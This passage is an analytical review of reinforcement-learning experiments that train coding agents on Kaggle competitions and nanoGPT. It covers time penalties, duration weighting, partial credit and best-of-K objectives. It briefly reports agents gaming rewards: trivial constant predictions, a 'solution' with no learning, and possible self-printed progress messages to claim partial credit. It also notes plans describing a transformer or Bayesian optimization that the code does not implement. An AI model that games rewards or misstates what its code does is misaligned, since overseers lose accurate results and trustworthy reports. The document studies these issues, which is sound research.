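To prevent this, Tian and Yang charge every failed program for the full time limit and subtract another 10:

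$$\tilde r_{\text{failed}} = -10 - \hat\rho\,\delta_{\max}$$

Both the −10 for failing and the time penalty for the full limit are necessary. The estimated penalty per second starts at zero, so at first only the −10 discourages crashing. Once the per-second penalty reaches 0.64, the −10 is not enough on its own, because an instant crash would score about −10.1, higher than the slow program's −72.9. Penalizing a failure for the full 1,200 seconds that Tian and Yang allow for the pizza task lowers its score to −778, below that of any valid program.

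The rule allows an agent to submit valid predictions without training a model. Giving every pizza request the same probability of success scores 0.5. If that takes 0.1 seconds, it earns 5 points per second, nearly eight times the rate of the 1-second program. This problem comes from using the raw score as the reward, since even a useless submission gets half the maximum.

### The zero point and fixed costs

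Adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference in the standard policy gradient, because the advantage compares each reward with the expected one. It does matter when the agent maximizes reward per hour, because the agent can run a quick program many more times and receive the extra amount each time. Whether a quick program ranks above a slow one therefore depends on which score counts as zero.

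With raw scores, the 1-second program earns 0.64 per second, more than 100 times the 0.0057 per second that the 115-second program earns. Even a program with a perfect score of 1 would be worth running only if it took no more than about 1.6 seconds, because a longer run would earn less than 0.64 per second.

If only gains above 0.64 count, the quick program gets no reward and the slow one scores higher. If gains above 0.63 count, the quick program scores higher again, at 0.01 per second compared with 0.00026 for the slow one.

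Fixed costs can reverse this result. Each attempt also takes time outside the program, for example while the agent writes the code. Let *z* be the score that counts as zero and *h* the overhead per attempt. The two programs have equal reward rates when

$$\frac{0.64 - z}{1 + h} = \frac{0.66 - z}{115 + h}$$

For *z* = 0.63, this gives *h* = 56 seconds. If each attempt has more overhead than that, the slow program has the higher reward rate.

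| Score that counts as zero | Quick program, reward per second | Slow program, reward per second | Overhead above which the slow program wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.0057 | 61 minutes |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 0.14 | 0.0014 | 13 minutes |
| 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.00026 | 56 seconds |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.00017 | none needed |

*Original calculation. The rates per second exclude overhead.*

Tian and Yang use the raw score as the reward for 15 of their 22 Kaggle tasks, including the pizza task. For the other seven, the reward is the program's relative position on the human leaderboard, so a program that finishes below everyone gets zero. They measure only the program's running time, not the time the agent spends writing it. The scoring and the timing both favor quick programs.

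Tian and Yang's nanoGPT reward starts from a validation loss of 10, which is close to the loss of an untrained network. Reaching the target of 3.28 earns 6.72 points, and lowering the loss by another 0.03 would add less than 0.5% to that. To compensate, they give a bonus of 5 points for reaching the target and up to 3 more for going below it. They leave these bonuses out when estimating how much reward a unit of time is worth, so the bonuses do not raise that value. For this task they also time the whole process from launch to exit, including compilation, which can take several minutes. This makes very short training runs less attractive.

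### Total reward or the best model

Optimizing a reward rate assumes that rewards add up. That assumption is reasonable for a company that builds a separate model for each of a thousand customers, since every finished model is useful. It is less reasonable for a Kaggle competition, where a second model with the same score adds nothing.

In 115 seconds, a machine could run the quick program 115 times or the slow program once. The quick runs' scores add up to 73.6, but if they all produce the same model, the best score is 0.64. The slow run scores 0.66, so it produces the better model despite the much lower total.

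Quick attempts are more useful if they differ from one another. If their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.008, the best of 115 attempts will score about 0.66 on average, the same as the slow program. An agent that keeps writing nearly the same logistic regression does not get this benefit.

One way to account for this is to count only improvements on the best result so far and divide the expected improvement by its cost. *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026) takes this approach because making a new hardware part can cost orders of magnitude more than changing a software setting. In the pizza example, one run of the quick program would raise the zero point to 0.64, and the slow program would then rank higher.

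But Astudillo and colleagues prove that this rule, too, can do arbitrarily worse than the best search. It can use up the whole budget on small trials that each promise a slight improvement, when a single trial that used much more of the budget would probably have beaten them all. They contrast this with packing a knapsack, where the items' values add up and choosing by value per unit of weight guarantees at least half the best possible total. No such guarantee exists when only the best result counts. Still, Xie and colleagues note that the rule works well on many practical problems.

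They propose an alternative based on the Pandora's Box problem from economics. Each box contains an unknown reward and costs something to open. The payoff is the best reward found minus the cost of every box opened. If the boxes are independent and the distributions of their rewards are known, there is an exact solution. Each box *x* has a fair value *g*, defined by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; f(x) - g)\big] = c(x)$$

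where *f*(*x*) is the reward and *c*(*x*) is the cost. The best strategy is to open the box with the highest fair value, and to stop once the best reward found is at least as high as the fair value of every unopened box.

If the result is certain, the fair value is the reward minus the cost. If a GPU costs two dollars an hour, the slow pizza program costs about six cents more than the quick one. It is the better choice if the extra 0.02 in score is worth more than that. A reward rate based on raw scores would subtract 73.6 points for its time, although no model can score more than 1.

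Whether speed should be rewarded also depends on the available budget. Running both pizza programs takes 116 seconds, so an agent with MLE-bench's 24 hours can run both. Dividing improvement by the amount of the budget a trial uses ignores how large the budget is. Xie and colleagues point out that if every trial uses the same amount, this rule makes the same choices whether that amount is 0.0001 or 1,000,000. Astudillo and colleagues describe a variant in which the penalty for trials that use more of the budget fades as the budget runs down, so the search begins with trials that use little and becomes more willing to try those that use a lot.

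### Removing time from the objective or charging for it

Whether the quick pizza program deserves a higher reward than the slow one depends on the reward's zero point, the fixed overhead, and whether every model counts or only the best. Duration weighting avoids these questions by trying to remove the effect of time. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* keeps the average score as its objective. Tian and Yang include time in theirs, so a slow program needs a higher score to be worthwhile.

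Duration weighting and a reward rate based on raw scores can have opposite effects on the same program. Duration weighting reinforces the slow pizza program especially strongly if it scores above expectation. Under the reward rate, the program's adjusted reward is −72.9, so training discourages it.

For someone who wants the best possible model within a generous time limit, duration weighting has the more suitable aim, even if it is flawed as a correction. Penalizing time makes more sense when computing costs matter or when the agent has to produce many useful models. Even then, a penalty based on the actual cost of computing is safer than one inferred from raw scores.

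## Training experiments on Kaggle competitions

Experiments only partly support the idea that training on scores pushes agents toward quick programs at the expense of better ones. Three studies have trained agents on Kaggle competitions and recorded how long some of the programs ran. Their results differ on whether training makes programs quicker and whether the slower ones are better. One of the studies also tested several changes to the training separately, and the largest gain came from giving failed programs credit for the steps they completed, which has little to do with speed.

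### The drift on the pizza task

Yang and colleagues chose twelve competitions that involve images, text or tables. For the main results, they did three training runs per task.

The direct evidence for the drift is a single plot from the pizza task. As training with plain PPO continued, the running time, averaged over 128 programs, fell steeply until the agent was writing the logistic regression that scored 0.64. It had abandoned the random forest, which scored slightly better, and the grid search, which scored much worse.

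The random forest's lead of 0.01 is too small to mean much. The best score had a standard error of 0.011 over the three full training runs on this task. Another plot shows a plain PPO run, apparently on the same task, that ended with logistic regression at 0.62, so two runs that ended with the same kind of model differed by 0.02, twice the random forest's lead.

The random forest that scored 0.66 also did not need most of its 115 seconds. The program tested 96 combinations of settings on three splits of the data and then trained a final model, which makes 289 forests at about 0.4 seconds each. With good settings chosen in advance, a single forest would have been nearly as quick as the logistic regression. Besides the text of the request, the program used nine facts about the person asking for pizza, such as the age of their account. Some of its advantage may come from these facts, which a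 quick program could also use.

The agent had few ambitious options in any case. Under its prompt, it had no internet access and should not use pretrained models that needed downloading. This ruled out fine-tuning an existing language model, a common approach to text classification that is slow but strong. On the pizza task, the agent could only choose between methods that needed little compute and methods that needed somewhat more.

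Training did not eliminate slow programs, but two of the slow ones were less ambitious than their plans. For a competition on grading school essays, a trained agent wrote a program that fitted 1,000 decision trees in 281 seconds and scored 0.73. The agent's plan, written above the code, included a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, but the code contains none. The plan for the 115-second pizza program included Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try, but the agent wrote an exhaustive grid search instead.

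### What duration weighting changed

With duration weighting, the agent found a program that used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the ones before. The program scored 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the logistic regression that the agent settled on without duration weighting. Across the tasks, the best programs from PPO with duration weighting scored 3.85% higher on average than those from plain PPO.

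Yang and colleagues give no margin of error or breakdown by task for this 3.85% average, so one task could account for most of it. This happened with another of their changes, in which half of the training prompts showed the agent one of its earlier programs and asked for an improvement. They say this change raised the best scores by an average of 8%. Recalculating from their published scores gives 8.1%, but most of that comes from a leaf classification task, where the error measure fell from 0.469 to 0.124. Without that task, the average gain is 2.2%. If they calculated the 3.85% in the same way, a 46% fall in error on one task would produce it with no gain on the other eleven.

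The request for improvements also makes the pizza result harder to interpret. Agents trained with it reached a best score of 0.663, compared with 0.643 for agents trained without it. The agents trained without it apparently still had duration weighting and partial credit, but they did only about as well as the logistic regression from plain PPO.

Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that an agent trained with duration weighting "stops favoring faster solutions", but they report in their results that average running time still fell. Both statements appear in the 2025 preprint and the 2026 version. The later version adds the figure of 3.85% and an explanation for the fall: "high-performing programs generally tend to be fast".

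This explanation weakens the original argument. If good programs tend to be fast, an agent that learns only from scores should become faster as it improves, so shorter running times alone are not evidence of bias. Yang and colleagues do not report how closely speed and score were related. The two high-scoring programs they print took 115 and 281 seconds, but they chose these as examples of slow solutions.

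### Partial credit for failed programs

Most programs fail early in training, and the partial credit of 0.1 per completed step helps the agent learn which of them came closest to working. Yang and colleagues reward seven steps:

- importing the software packages
- loading the data
- defining a model
- reporting the training loss
- finishing the training
- reporting the loss on test data
- predicting the test labels

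A separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, which does not change during training, inserts a print statement after each of these steps in the agent's code. The system then runs the program and searches its output for the printed messages.

Suppose all 128 programs in a batch fail, half after one step and half after three. Without partial credit, they all earn −10. Once the agent expects that reward, every advantage is zero and the policy stays the same. With partial credit, the rewards are −9.9 and −9.7, so the advantages are −0.1 and +0.1. The agent can learn to write programs that get further, even before any of them works.

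An agent could try to collect this credit by printing the messages itself. Yang and colleagues report that using a model whose weights stay fixed to insert the print statements largely prevents this. The small size of the rewards also helps, since all seven messages together earn far less than a valid submission does.

The best programs from PPO with partial credit scored on average 22.06% higher than those from plain PPO, almost six times the gain from duration weighting. In plots for three of the tasks, average scores rose and leveled off sooner with partial credit. On the plant disease recognition task, one run without partial credit never produced a valid submission, and Yang and colleagues saw such failures more often without it. Some of the 22.06% gain may therefore come from fewer failed runs rather than from better models.

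Yang and colleagues also blame limited feedback for a program that used no machine learning. The competition task is to pick out the words in a tweet that convey its sentiment. The score is the Jaccard similarity between the chosen words and the correct ones, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The agent settled on code that computes the Jaccard similarity between each word and the whole tweet, then picks the word with the highest value. Every word ties, so the code as printed always picks the first one.

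Skipping the training is a much clearer case of low ambition than using logistic regression. It can be explained without a bias toward quick programs, because a program that reliably writes a valid file gets about ten points more than one that tries to train a model and crashes. Partial credit helps the agent get more ambitious programs working, but as described it does not penalize skipping the training, because the reward for a valid submission is only the grader's score. It also does little for slow programs that time out, which still get close to −10.

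The study's headline result was a different 22%, the average lead of the trained 3-billion-parameter agents over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024 that the researchers prompted repeatedly without further training. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, and it does not isolate the effect of running time because the two systems differed in almost every respect.

### A student's repetition of the pizza experiment

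In 2026, a Stanford student repeated the pizza experiment for a course report. The student used Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model specialized in programming, and replaced PPO with GRPO. The student first fine-tuned the model on examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning for 100 updates of 128 programs each, with partial credit but no duration weighting.

In an initial test, only 2 of the agent's 128 programs produced valid submissions, but by the last update all 128 did. The agent had settled on a single method, which gives each word a weight based on how often it occurs and feeds these weights into a logistic regression. The final score was 0.629.

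The course report supports the observation that agents converge on logistic regression for this task, but it does not show that speed was the reason. The examples used for fine-tuning may already have favored that approach, and the student does not say whether the training was asynchronous. The final programs also repeatedly received exactly the same score, which under GRPO provides no training signal toward a better method or a faster one.

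The student also tried reusing earlier valid programs in later updates, so that the agent would not lose its rare early successes. At first, these included programs that gave every request the same probability of success and scored exactly 0.5. The run that included them ended at 0.567, while two runs that excluded them reached 0.629 and 0.630. Reusing trivial solutions could plausibly entrench them, but the student's table lists only one training step for the weaker run and 85 and 100 for the others, so the comparison is weak evidence.

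In a separate test with a model from the Phi family, the mean running time of programs rose from 2.66 to 64.33 seconds during training, while the share of valid submissions rose from 3.1% to 91.4%. The student's explanation is that a program with an early error stops almost at once, while a working program goes on to train a model and make predictions.

These averages do not show whether the working programs became slower. If failed programs took no time, the average for working ones fell from about 86 seconds at the beginning to 70 at the end. If each failure took two seconds, it rose from about 23 seconds to 70.

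The same problem affects the plot from Yang and colleagues, which also averages over 128 programs. At the start of training, only about one program in 128 was valid. If that program ran for 115 seconds and the other 127 crashed immediately, the average would be just 0.9 seconds. So if the plot includes failures and starts at the beginning of training, the high early average must come mostly from programs that failed slowly, for example by timing out. Part of the later fall would then come from the agent learning to avoid such failures, not from giving up good but slow methods. A plot of valid programs alone would settle this, but Yang and colleagues do not provide one.

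### Charging for time on 22 competitions

Tian and Yang compared plain reinforcement learning with their own method, which subtracts a penalty for running time from the reward. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on each of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench's smaller "Lite" set, with three runs per method. Under both methods, the agent repeatedly received one of its own earlier programs and tried to improve it.

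They measured the agents' average score after a given amount of program running time. At the final time budget, the agents whose training accounted for running time scored 19.2% higher on average. This figure excludes the competitions with the largest and smallest improvements so that a single extreme result cannot dominate it.

The measure favors quick programs by design. In the same running time, an agent whose programs take 5 seconds can complete 2.6 times as many rounds of improvement as one whose programs take 13 seconds. The result is therefore good evidence that penalizing running time helps an agent use a limited time budget well. It does not show which agent would produce the better model given plenty of time, because Tian and Yang compare average scores at a fixed time budget rather than the best scores eventually reached.

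Those running times come from an example competition to identify which of three authors wrote a passage of horror fiction. The agent trained by plain reinforcement learning combined two kinds of text features and fitted 1,200 boosted trees, which took 13 seconds and gave a log loss of 0.727. The agent whose training took running time into account used simple counts and logistic regression, which took 5 seconds and gave a log loss of 0.469. Log loss measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, and lower is better. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 48% and 63% for the correct author, compared with 33% for guessing.

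Here plain reinforcement learning led to a program that was slower and scored worse than the simpler one, the opposite of the drift on the pizza task. The simpler program was not the best possible, however. On the same competition, the agents trained by Yang and colleagues reached an average log loss of 0.404 with their best program out of 128, but the running time of those programs is unknown.

The training system may explain why plain reinforcement learning did not lead to very quick programs in this case. Tian and Yang put all 128 programs in a queue and run 16 at a time. If each update waits for the whole queue, as their description suggests, quick programs cannot displace slow ones. They also gave both agents a bonus of 0.5 for any program that beat every saved solution. Since working models often differ in score by only a few hundredths, this bonus is a strong incentive to try something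 new. Their model was also newer and could write longer programs, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate any one of these possible causes.

The plain agent was also under time pressure. Tian and Yang describe a single base prompt, presumably given to both agents, that includes an instruction to keep training efficient by using only some of the rows or features. When asking for an improvement, they also told the agent how long its earlier program had taken.

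The computing environment limited ambition even more. Each program had two CPU cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and, on most tasks, ten minutes to finish. Tian and Yang mention no GPU for running the programs. At least nine of the 22 competitions involve images, such as telling cats from dogs or detecting skin cancer, and strong solutions to these usually train large neural networks on GPUs. Few of those methods could finish within these limits. The 19.2% gain comes from a setting where nearly all the feasible methods needed little compute.

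### The nanoGPT experiment

Tian and Yang also trained agents to improve scripts for the nanoGPT speedrun. At the final time budget, the agent trained with their method got the validation loss 85.7% further below the target of 3.28 than the baseline did. For example, if the baseline had finished at 3.270, the agent would have finished at about 3.261.

The baseline agent's reward also depended on how long a script took to reach the target, with a bonus for going further below the target. The experiment therefore compares two ways of rewarding speed, and cannot show what happens when an agent has no reason to save time. It was also short, with two runs of ten training steps for each method.

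The setup discouraged timid changes. The agent described its changes in words, and a much stronger model, GPT 5.6 Terra, wrote the code. Under Tian and Yang's prompt, adjusting a single setting, such as the batch size or learning rate, counts as a wasted attempt. When choosing earlier scripts for the agent to improve, they reserved half of the places for scripts with many changed lines. In their main example, the agent proposed rewriting part of the optimizer as custom GPU code and raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. These ideas are fairly ambitious, but the prompt and the selection of scripts encouraged them.

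### Where the results conflict

| | Yang and colleagues | Student's course report | Tian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Kaggle competitions | 12 | 1 | 22 |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO, after fine-tuning on examples | PPO |
| Adjustment for time | Duration weighting | None | Price on running time |
| Running time | Fell during training, with and without the adjustment | Rose during a separate test with a Phi model | 5 seconds with the adjustment and 13 without, in one example |
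| Logistic regression compared with boosted trees | Worse (0.62 against 0.67) | No comparison (logistic regression scored 0.629) | Better (log loss 0.469 against 0.727) |

*In the last row, higher scores are better except for log loss.*

The disagreement about running time may be largely due to differences in which programs failed. Average running time rises when working programs replace ones that crash immediately, and falls when quick successes replace slow failures. None of the three studies separates these effects from a change in the methods that working programs use.

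The disagreement about quality is harder to explain, but the results may not contradict each other. Boosted trees did better on what appears to be the pizza task, and logistic regression did better on the horror fiction task. Both comparisons were between individual programs that also differed in features and settings, so they do not establish that slower programs are generally better. Without such a rule, a drift toward quick programs is not necessarily a loss. To measure the loss on a given task, researchers would need to compare the best quick program with the best slow one, after similar effort on both.

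The studies report very different run times for the pizza competition, so "slow" means something different in each. Yang and colleagues' agent ended up with programs that ran in under a second. The student's Qwen agent also settled on logistic regression, but its programs took 7.7 seconds on average. Tian and Yang raised the time limit from 10 to 20 minutes because they found that almost no honest attempt could finish within 10. They attribute this to the size of the dataset, but that cannot be the whole explanation if the other agents finished in seconds. Slower processors or more elaborate programs could account for the rest.

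The training settings may also help explain why one agent narrowed its methods so sharply. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for the agent, ten times the rate that Tian and Yang used. They also list 100 PPO epochs, which normally means that the algorithm reuses each batch 100 times. Values below about ten are more typical. Repeated training on the same few successes could make an agent settle early on whatever worked first, although PPO's limit on each update restrains this effect. Yang and colleagues do not report results with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs.

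### The search for further replications

No other published study appears to have repeated the comparison between plain PPO and duration weighting. The closest work trains similar agents for other purposes.

*AceGRPO* (2026) uses the type of asynchronous training that Yang and colleagues blame for the drift. The system adds its programs' results to a shared store and chooses starting points for new attempts from that store as it grows. To test whether quick programs gain an advantage in this system, the researchers could compare the running times of the programs written with those of the programs used for updates.

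*ML-Agent* (2025) avoids much of the waiting by training on single steps instead of complete attempts. On tasks outside its training set, the agent's average gain was 15.91%, compared with 2.86% when trained on complete attempts. Fine-tuning the agent before reinforcement learning to produce varied and correctly formatted actions made an even larger difference. Without it, the agent's results on those tasks became 6.20% worse. This suggests that the range of methods an agent can already use may matter at least as much as how training treats time, although the experiment does not separate the effects of variety and correct formatting.

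## A training experiment in which every run had the same length

In Si and colleagues' nanoGPT experiment, agents drifted toward easy solutions even though every run took the same time. This shouldn't have happened if agents drift only because easy solutions finish sooner. The experiment suggests that an agent can also drift this way because ambitious ideas fail more often, even if they take no longer to run.

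### How the ideas earned rewards

Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to propose research ideas in plain language. A second language model turned each idea into changes to an existing training script. It drafted ten versions in parallel and revised any that didn't fit the script, and the system ran the first one that did. Training changed only the model that proposed the ideas, so the system couldn't get better at programming, but the first model could learn which ideas the second model could implement.

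One of the two tasks used nanoGPT, and each run took 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The other was to improve a GRPO script that teaches a small language model to solve math problems, also with a fixed training time. On both tasks, an idea earned zero if its code failed.

| | nanoGPT | Math training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a working idea | 1 / validation loss | Validation accuracy |
| Ideas per update | 128 | 256 |
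| Reward of the unmodified script | 0.307 | 0.480 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.194 | 0.253 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.246 (68 epochs) | 0.343 (40 epochs) |
| Best reward in each epoch | No upward trend | No upward trend |

*An epoch is one round of proposing, running and updating. The first value for the unmodified script is calculated from its loss of 3.255.*

Even at the end of training, the average idea earned less than the unmodified script would have. Failures probably account for most of the gap on nanoGPT. Fewer failures could also explain the whole rise from 0.194 to 0.246, without any improvement in the ideas that worked. If every working idea had matched the unmodified script, that rise would mean that the share of working ideas grew from 63% to 80%.

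Si and colleagues convert the two averages into validation losses of 5.150 and 4.066 by taking their reciprocals. Because the averages include zeros for failed code, these figures greatly overstate the loss of a typical working model.

### The retreat to two easy ideas

In the first nanoGPT epoch, 51 of the 128 proposals were versions of two simple ideas. One was to replace RMSNorm, which rescales the signals inside a network, with the similar LayerNorm. The other was to keep a running average of the model's weights during training and evaluate the model with the averaged weights. By the last epoch, 119 of the 128 proposals were versions of these two ideas.

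Averaging the weights is a good idea. In a separate search experiment, three stronger models each used it in their best nanoGPT solution. But those solutions combined it with many other changes, while Qwen3-30B had almost stopped proposing anything else.

On both tasks, the reasoning the agent wrote before each idea also became much shorter during training, while the ideas themselves stayed about the same length. Si and colleagues compared the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning to the 30% with the shortest over the first 20 epochs, and found that the code failed more often for ideas with longer reasoning. They suggest that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, which the programming model is more likely to get wrong, so the agent gets more reward by thinking briefly and proposing safer ideas.

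This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a correlation. The agent's 8,192-token output limit may also have contributed, because some of the longest reasoning may have reached the limit before the agent had stated a complete idea.

There is better evidence that complex ideas fail more often. In the search experiment, most coding errors came from complicated changes or from software packages the environment didn't support. One failed proposal, from Claude Opus 4.5, was to blend each token's representation with those of the previous two or three tokens before each attention layer. Si and colleagues note that this resembles a recently published technique. The proposal would have earned a reward of zero under the rules of the reinforcement learning experiment.

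The nanoGPT reward penalizes such failures heavily. The lowest loss in the search experiment was 3.141, which corresponds to a reward of 0.318. An idea that good would have a higher average reward than the unmodified script only if it failed less than 3.5% of the time. This is a milder form of the incentive that a reward of −10 creates. On the math task, the best idea in the search reached 69.4% accuracy and could have failed 31% of the time before its average reward fell to that of the unmodified script. The best reward stayed flat on that task too, so a plateau may not require a reward that penalizes failure so heavily.

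Training also favored the easy ideas from the start because they were common, like the quick programs in the earlier calculation. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, call this "frequency dominance". If all 51 easy ideas in the first epoch worked and matched the unmodified script, each would have an advantage of 0.113, for a total of about 5.8. A single idea with a reward of 0.318 would have an advantage of 0.124, so the total push toward the easy ideas would be about 46 times as strong.

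### What equal running times rule out

Every successful nanoGPT run lasted 25 minutes, so easy ideas couldn't displace ambitious ones by finishing first. Duration weighting would have multiplied all these runs' contributions by the same number, leaving their relative weights unchanged. Time still affected the score, because an idea that slows down each training step allows fewer steps in 25 minutes. That is a legitimate disadvantage when the goal is fast training, and the loss already reflects it.

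Differences in running time therefore can't explain why this agent settled on two ideas. A risk of failure and an objective based on average reward can be enough to cause this behavior.

Running time may still have mattered for Yang and colleagues' agent, whose programs did differ in speed. Si and colleagues also describe only one main training run per task, with one model, so it is unclear how often training would lead to such a narrow set of ideas.

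The researchers also did not test the risk of failure separately from the objective. They list a more capable programming model and better incentives for exploration as possible improvements, and it isn't obvious which matters more. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) turns this choice into a test question, using a description that matches their experiment. It counts improving the programming model as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the objective, because more than 90% of ideas already ran successfully. But that figure comes from Claude models programming their own nanoGPT ideas. When GPT-5 programmed ideas from other models, between 42% and 78% ran.

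There is also evidence that the objective matters. In the search experiment, GPT-5 proposed 800 ideas for nanoGPT. Those that only changed settings, such as the learning rate, had an average loss of 3.254 and a lowest loss of 3.195. Those that changed the algorithm had a much higher average loss, 3.894, but a lower minimum, 3.170. An agent rewarded for its average result should therefore stick to adjusting settings, while one rewarded for its best result should try new algorithms. Comparing the lowest losses somewhat favors the algorithmic ideas, because GPT-5 proposed more than five times as many of them.

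### Attempted remedies and evolutionary search

Si and colleagues tried to prevent the narrowing in three ways, all on the math task. They added ideas and results from the previous epoch to the agent's prompt, which did not clearly help. They added a bonus of up to 0.3 to the reward for longer output, which kept the agent's reasoning from shrinking but didn't raise the total reward. The bonus was about as large as the average reward for accuracy, so the agent could increase its reward as much by writing more as by having good ideas. Finally, they penalized ideas that shared many words with those of the previous epoch. The ideas stayed varied, but accuracy rose no faster than in the main run.

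They stopped all these runs early, so the remedies might have helped later.

Evolutionary search, which doesn't train the model that proposes ideas, worked much better. The system keeps a record of past ideas and their results. Some prompts show the model past ideas that beat the unmodified script and tell it to combine them, while others tell it to propose ideas unlike anything tried so far. The share of prompts for combinations starts at half and grows over time. A failed idea uses up one attempt but doesn't make later proposals more cautious.

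Within ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 found a script that reached the speedrun's target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the unmodified script. The best human entry at the time took 2.1 minutes. These results do not show whether ideas that do well in 25-minute runs also help in longer ones. On the math task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4%, mostly by tuning settings, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course.

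The search experiment isn't a fair comparison with reinforcement learning, because it used much stronger models than Qwen3-30B. Its comparison of evolutionary search with independent sampling is more informative, since both used GPT-5 and the same number of attempts. Evolutionary search clearly did better, so building on earlier results was useful in itself.

### Rewarding the best idea in a group

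Training can also directly optimize max@K, the expected highest reward among *K* samples from the agent. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) applies this objective to coding, where the reward can be the number of tests a program passes.

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, give a simple way to calculate the advantages. For each sample, take the average best reward over all groups of *K* that include it, and subtract the average best reward over all groups of *K* that leave it out:

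$$\hat{A}_i = u_i - v_i$$

Suppose an agent proposes five ideas for nanoGPT. Three are copies of a safe idea that matches the unmodified script and earns 0.307. The other two are attempts at an ambitious idea. One works and earns 0.318, and the other crashes and earns zero.

With *K* = 4, the successful ambitious idea is in every group except one. The groups with it have a best reward of 0.318 and the group without it has a best reward of 0.307, so the idea's advantage is 0.011. A safe idea is in four groups, three of which also contain the successful ambitious idea, and the best rewards of those four groups average about 0.315. The group without the safe idea has a best reward of 0.318, so the safe idea's advantage is about −0.003. The same calculation applies to the crashed idea.

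| Idea | Reward | Advantage based on the average | Advantage based on the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (three copies) | 0.307 each | +0.059 each | −0.003 each |
| Ambitious, works | 0.318 | +0.070 | +0.011 |
| Ambitious, crashes | 0 | −0.248 | −0.003 |
| Both ambitious attempts together | | −0.178 | +0.008 |

*Original calculation. The average-based advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.*

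The average-based objective discourages the ambitious idea because a crash lowers the average more than a success raises it. Under the best-based objective, a crash does no more harm than repeating a safe solution, so that objective encourages the ambitious idea.

However, an agent learns little from ordinary groups under best-based training. If both ambitious attempts had crashed, every group of four would have had a best reward of 0.307, and all the advantages would have been zero. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that learning for this objective is, in general, *K* times more demanding than ordinary reinforcement learning.

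### Whether best scores improved

Best-based training has raised best scores in several experiments, but the clearest one suggests that the objective does little on its own. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on a single problem with the aim of finding one excellent solution. Their objective is

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]$$

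where *r* is the reward. A small β makes the objective behave like the average, and a large one makes it behave like the maximum. The method adjusts β during training, because a high value causes instability early on and a low one provides too little signal later. The system also reuses earlier solutions as starting points, favoring those with high rewards but leaving some chance for the rest.

One of the problems was to write a fast GPU kernel, which is code that performs a specific calculation on a GPU. The researchers repeated the experiment on this problem with parts of the method removed, keeping the number of attempts at 25,600.

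| | Reusing earlier solutions | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Training that favors the best | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Training on the average | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| No training | 2,061 | 5,352 |

*Running time of the best kernel in microseconds; lower is better. The best human kernel took 1,371.*

When every attempt started from scratch, changing the objective cut the best time by only 1%. When attempts built on earlier solutions, it cut the time by 39%, and training on the average was barely better than no training. These figures appear to come from one run per setting, but the differences between the columns are far too large to be luck. Changing only the objective in Si and colleagues' experiment might therefore have achieved little, because their agent started from the same script every time.

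Other comparisons show smaller gains. Takashiro and colleagues trained two models on math problems and measured how often at least one of 256 answers was correct. Their method improved this rate by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for the other compared with an earlier max@K method, and it also beat GRPO. The rewards depended only on whether an answer was right or wrong, so the results may not carry over to programs with graded scores.

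Lin and colleagues trained models on 12 programming contests in which solutions receive a score. They ranked the programs in each group, gave the best one an extra-large reward, and gave the other working programs some credit. Qwen3-8B reached a rating of 987 on a set of similar contests, compared with 903 for ordinary GRPO and 926 when only the best program received a reward. Ranking without the extra reward gave 960, so most of the improvement over GRPO came from putting scores on a common scale. A variant based on exponential weighting, like the objective of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, scored 904. On 8 of the 12 training contests, the full method's best program was better than those of the alternatives or was found earlier.

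Favoring the best result doesn't necessarily keep an agent's ideas varied. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) applied Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method to four mathematical problems with a smaller model. After six epochs, one family of solutions made up 82% to 93% of the valid attempts, similar to the 93% that Si and colleagues' agent reached with GRPO. *CURIO* (2026) warns that strongly favoring high rewards can reduce exploration of promising directions that don't yet score well.

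Riaz and colleagues added a bonus for attempts on which five versions of the model disagreed. The bonus preserved more variety and raised the best reward on three of the four problems, although the gains were tiny. In the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, the best total radius rose from 2.6302 to 2.6359. The researchers ran each setting only once.

### Better best scores from ordinary GRPO

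Average-based training can still raise best scores if the reward is different. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used ordinary GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to suggest improvements to Kaggle solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then implemented the improvements. They trained on 10 competitions and tested on 51 others, scoring each result from 0 to 100 relative to human contestants. The average over three attempts rose from 53.2 to 58.4, and the best of three rose more, from 56.6 to 63.1.

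Their reward may explain the difference from Si and colleagues' result. A suggestion earns 1 if it improves the current solution and 0 if it doesn't, whether the code crashes or runs without improving anything. Badly formatted suggestions earn −1. A safe change that achieves nothing therefore earns no more than an ambitious failure. In the five-idea example, the successful ambitious idea would earn 1 and the other four would earn 0. The two ambitious attempts would have a combined advantage of +0.6, so even average-based training would favor them.

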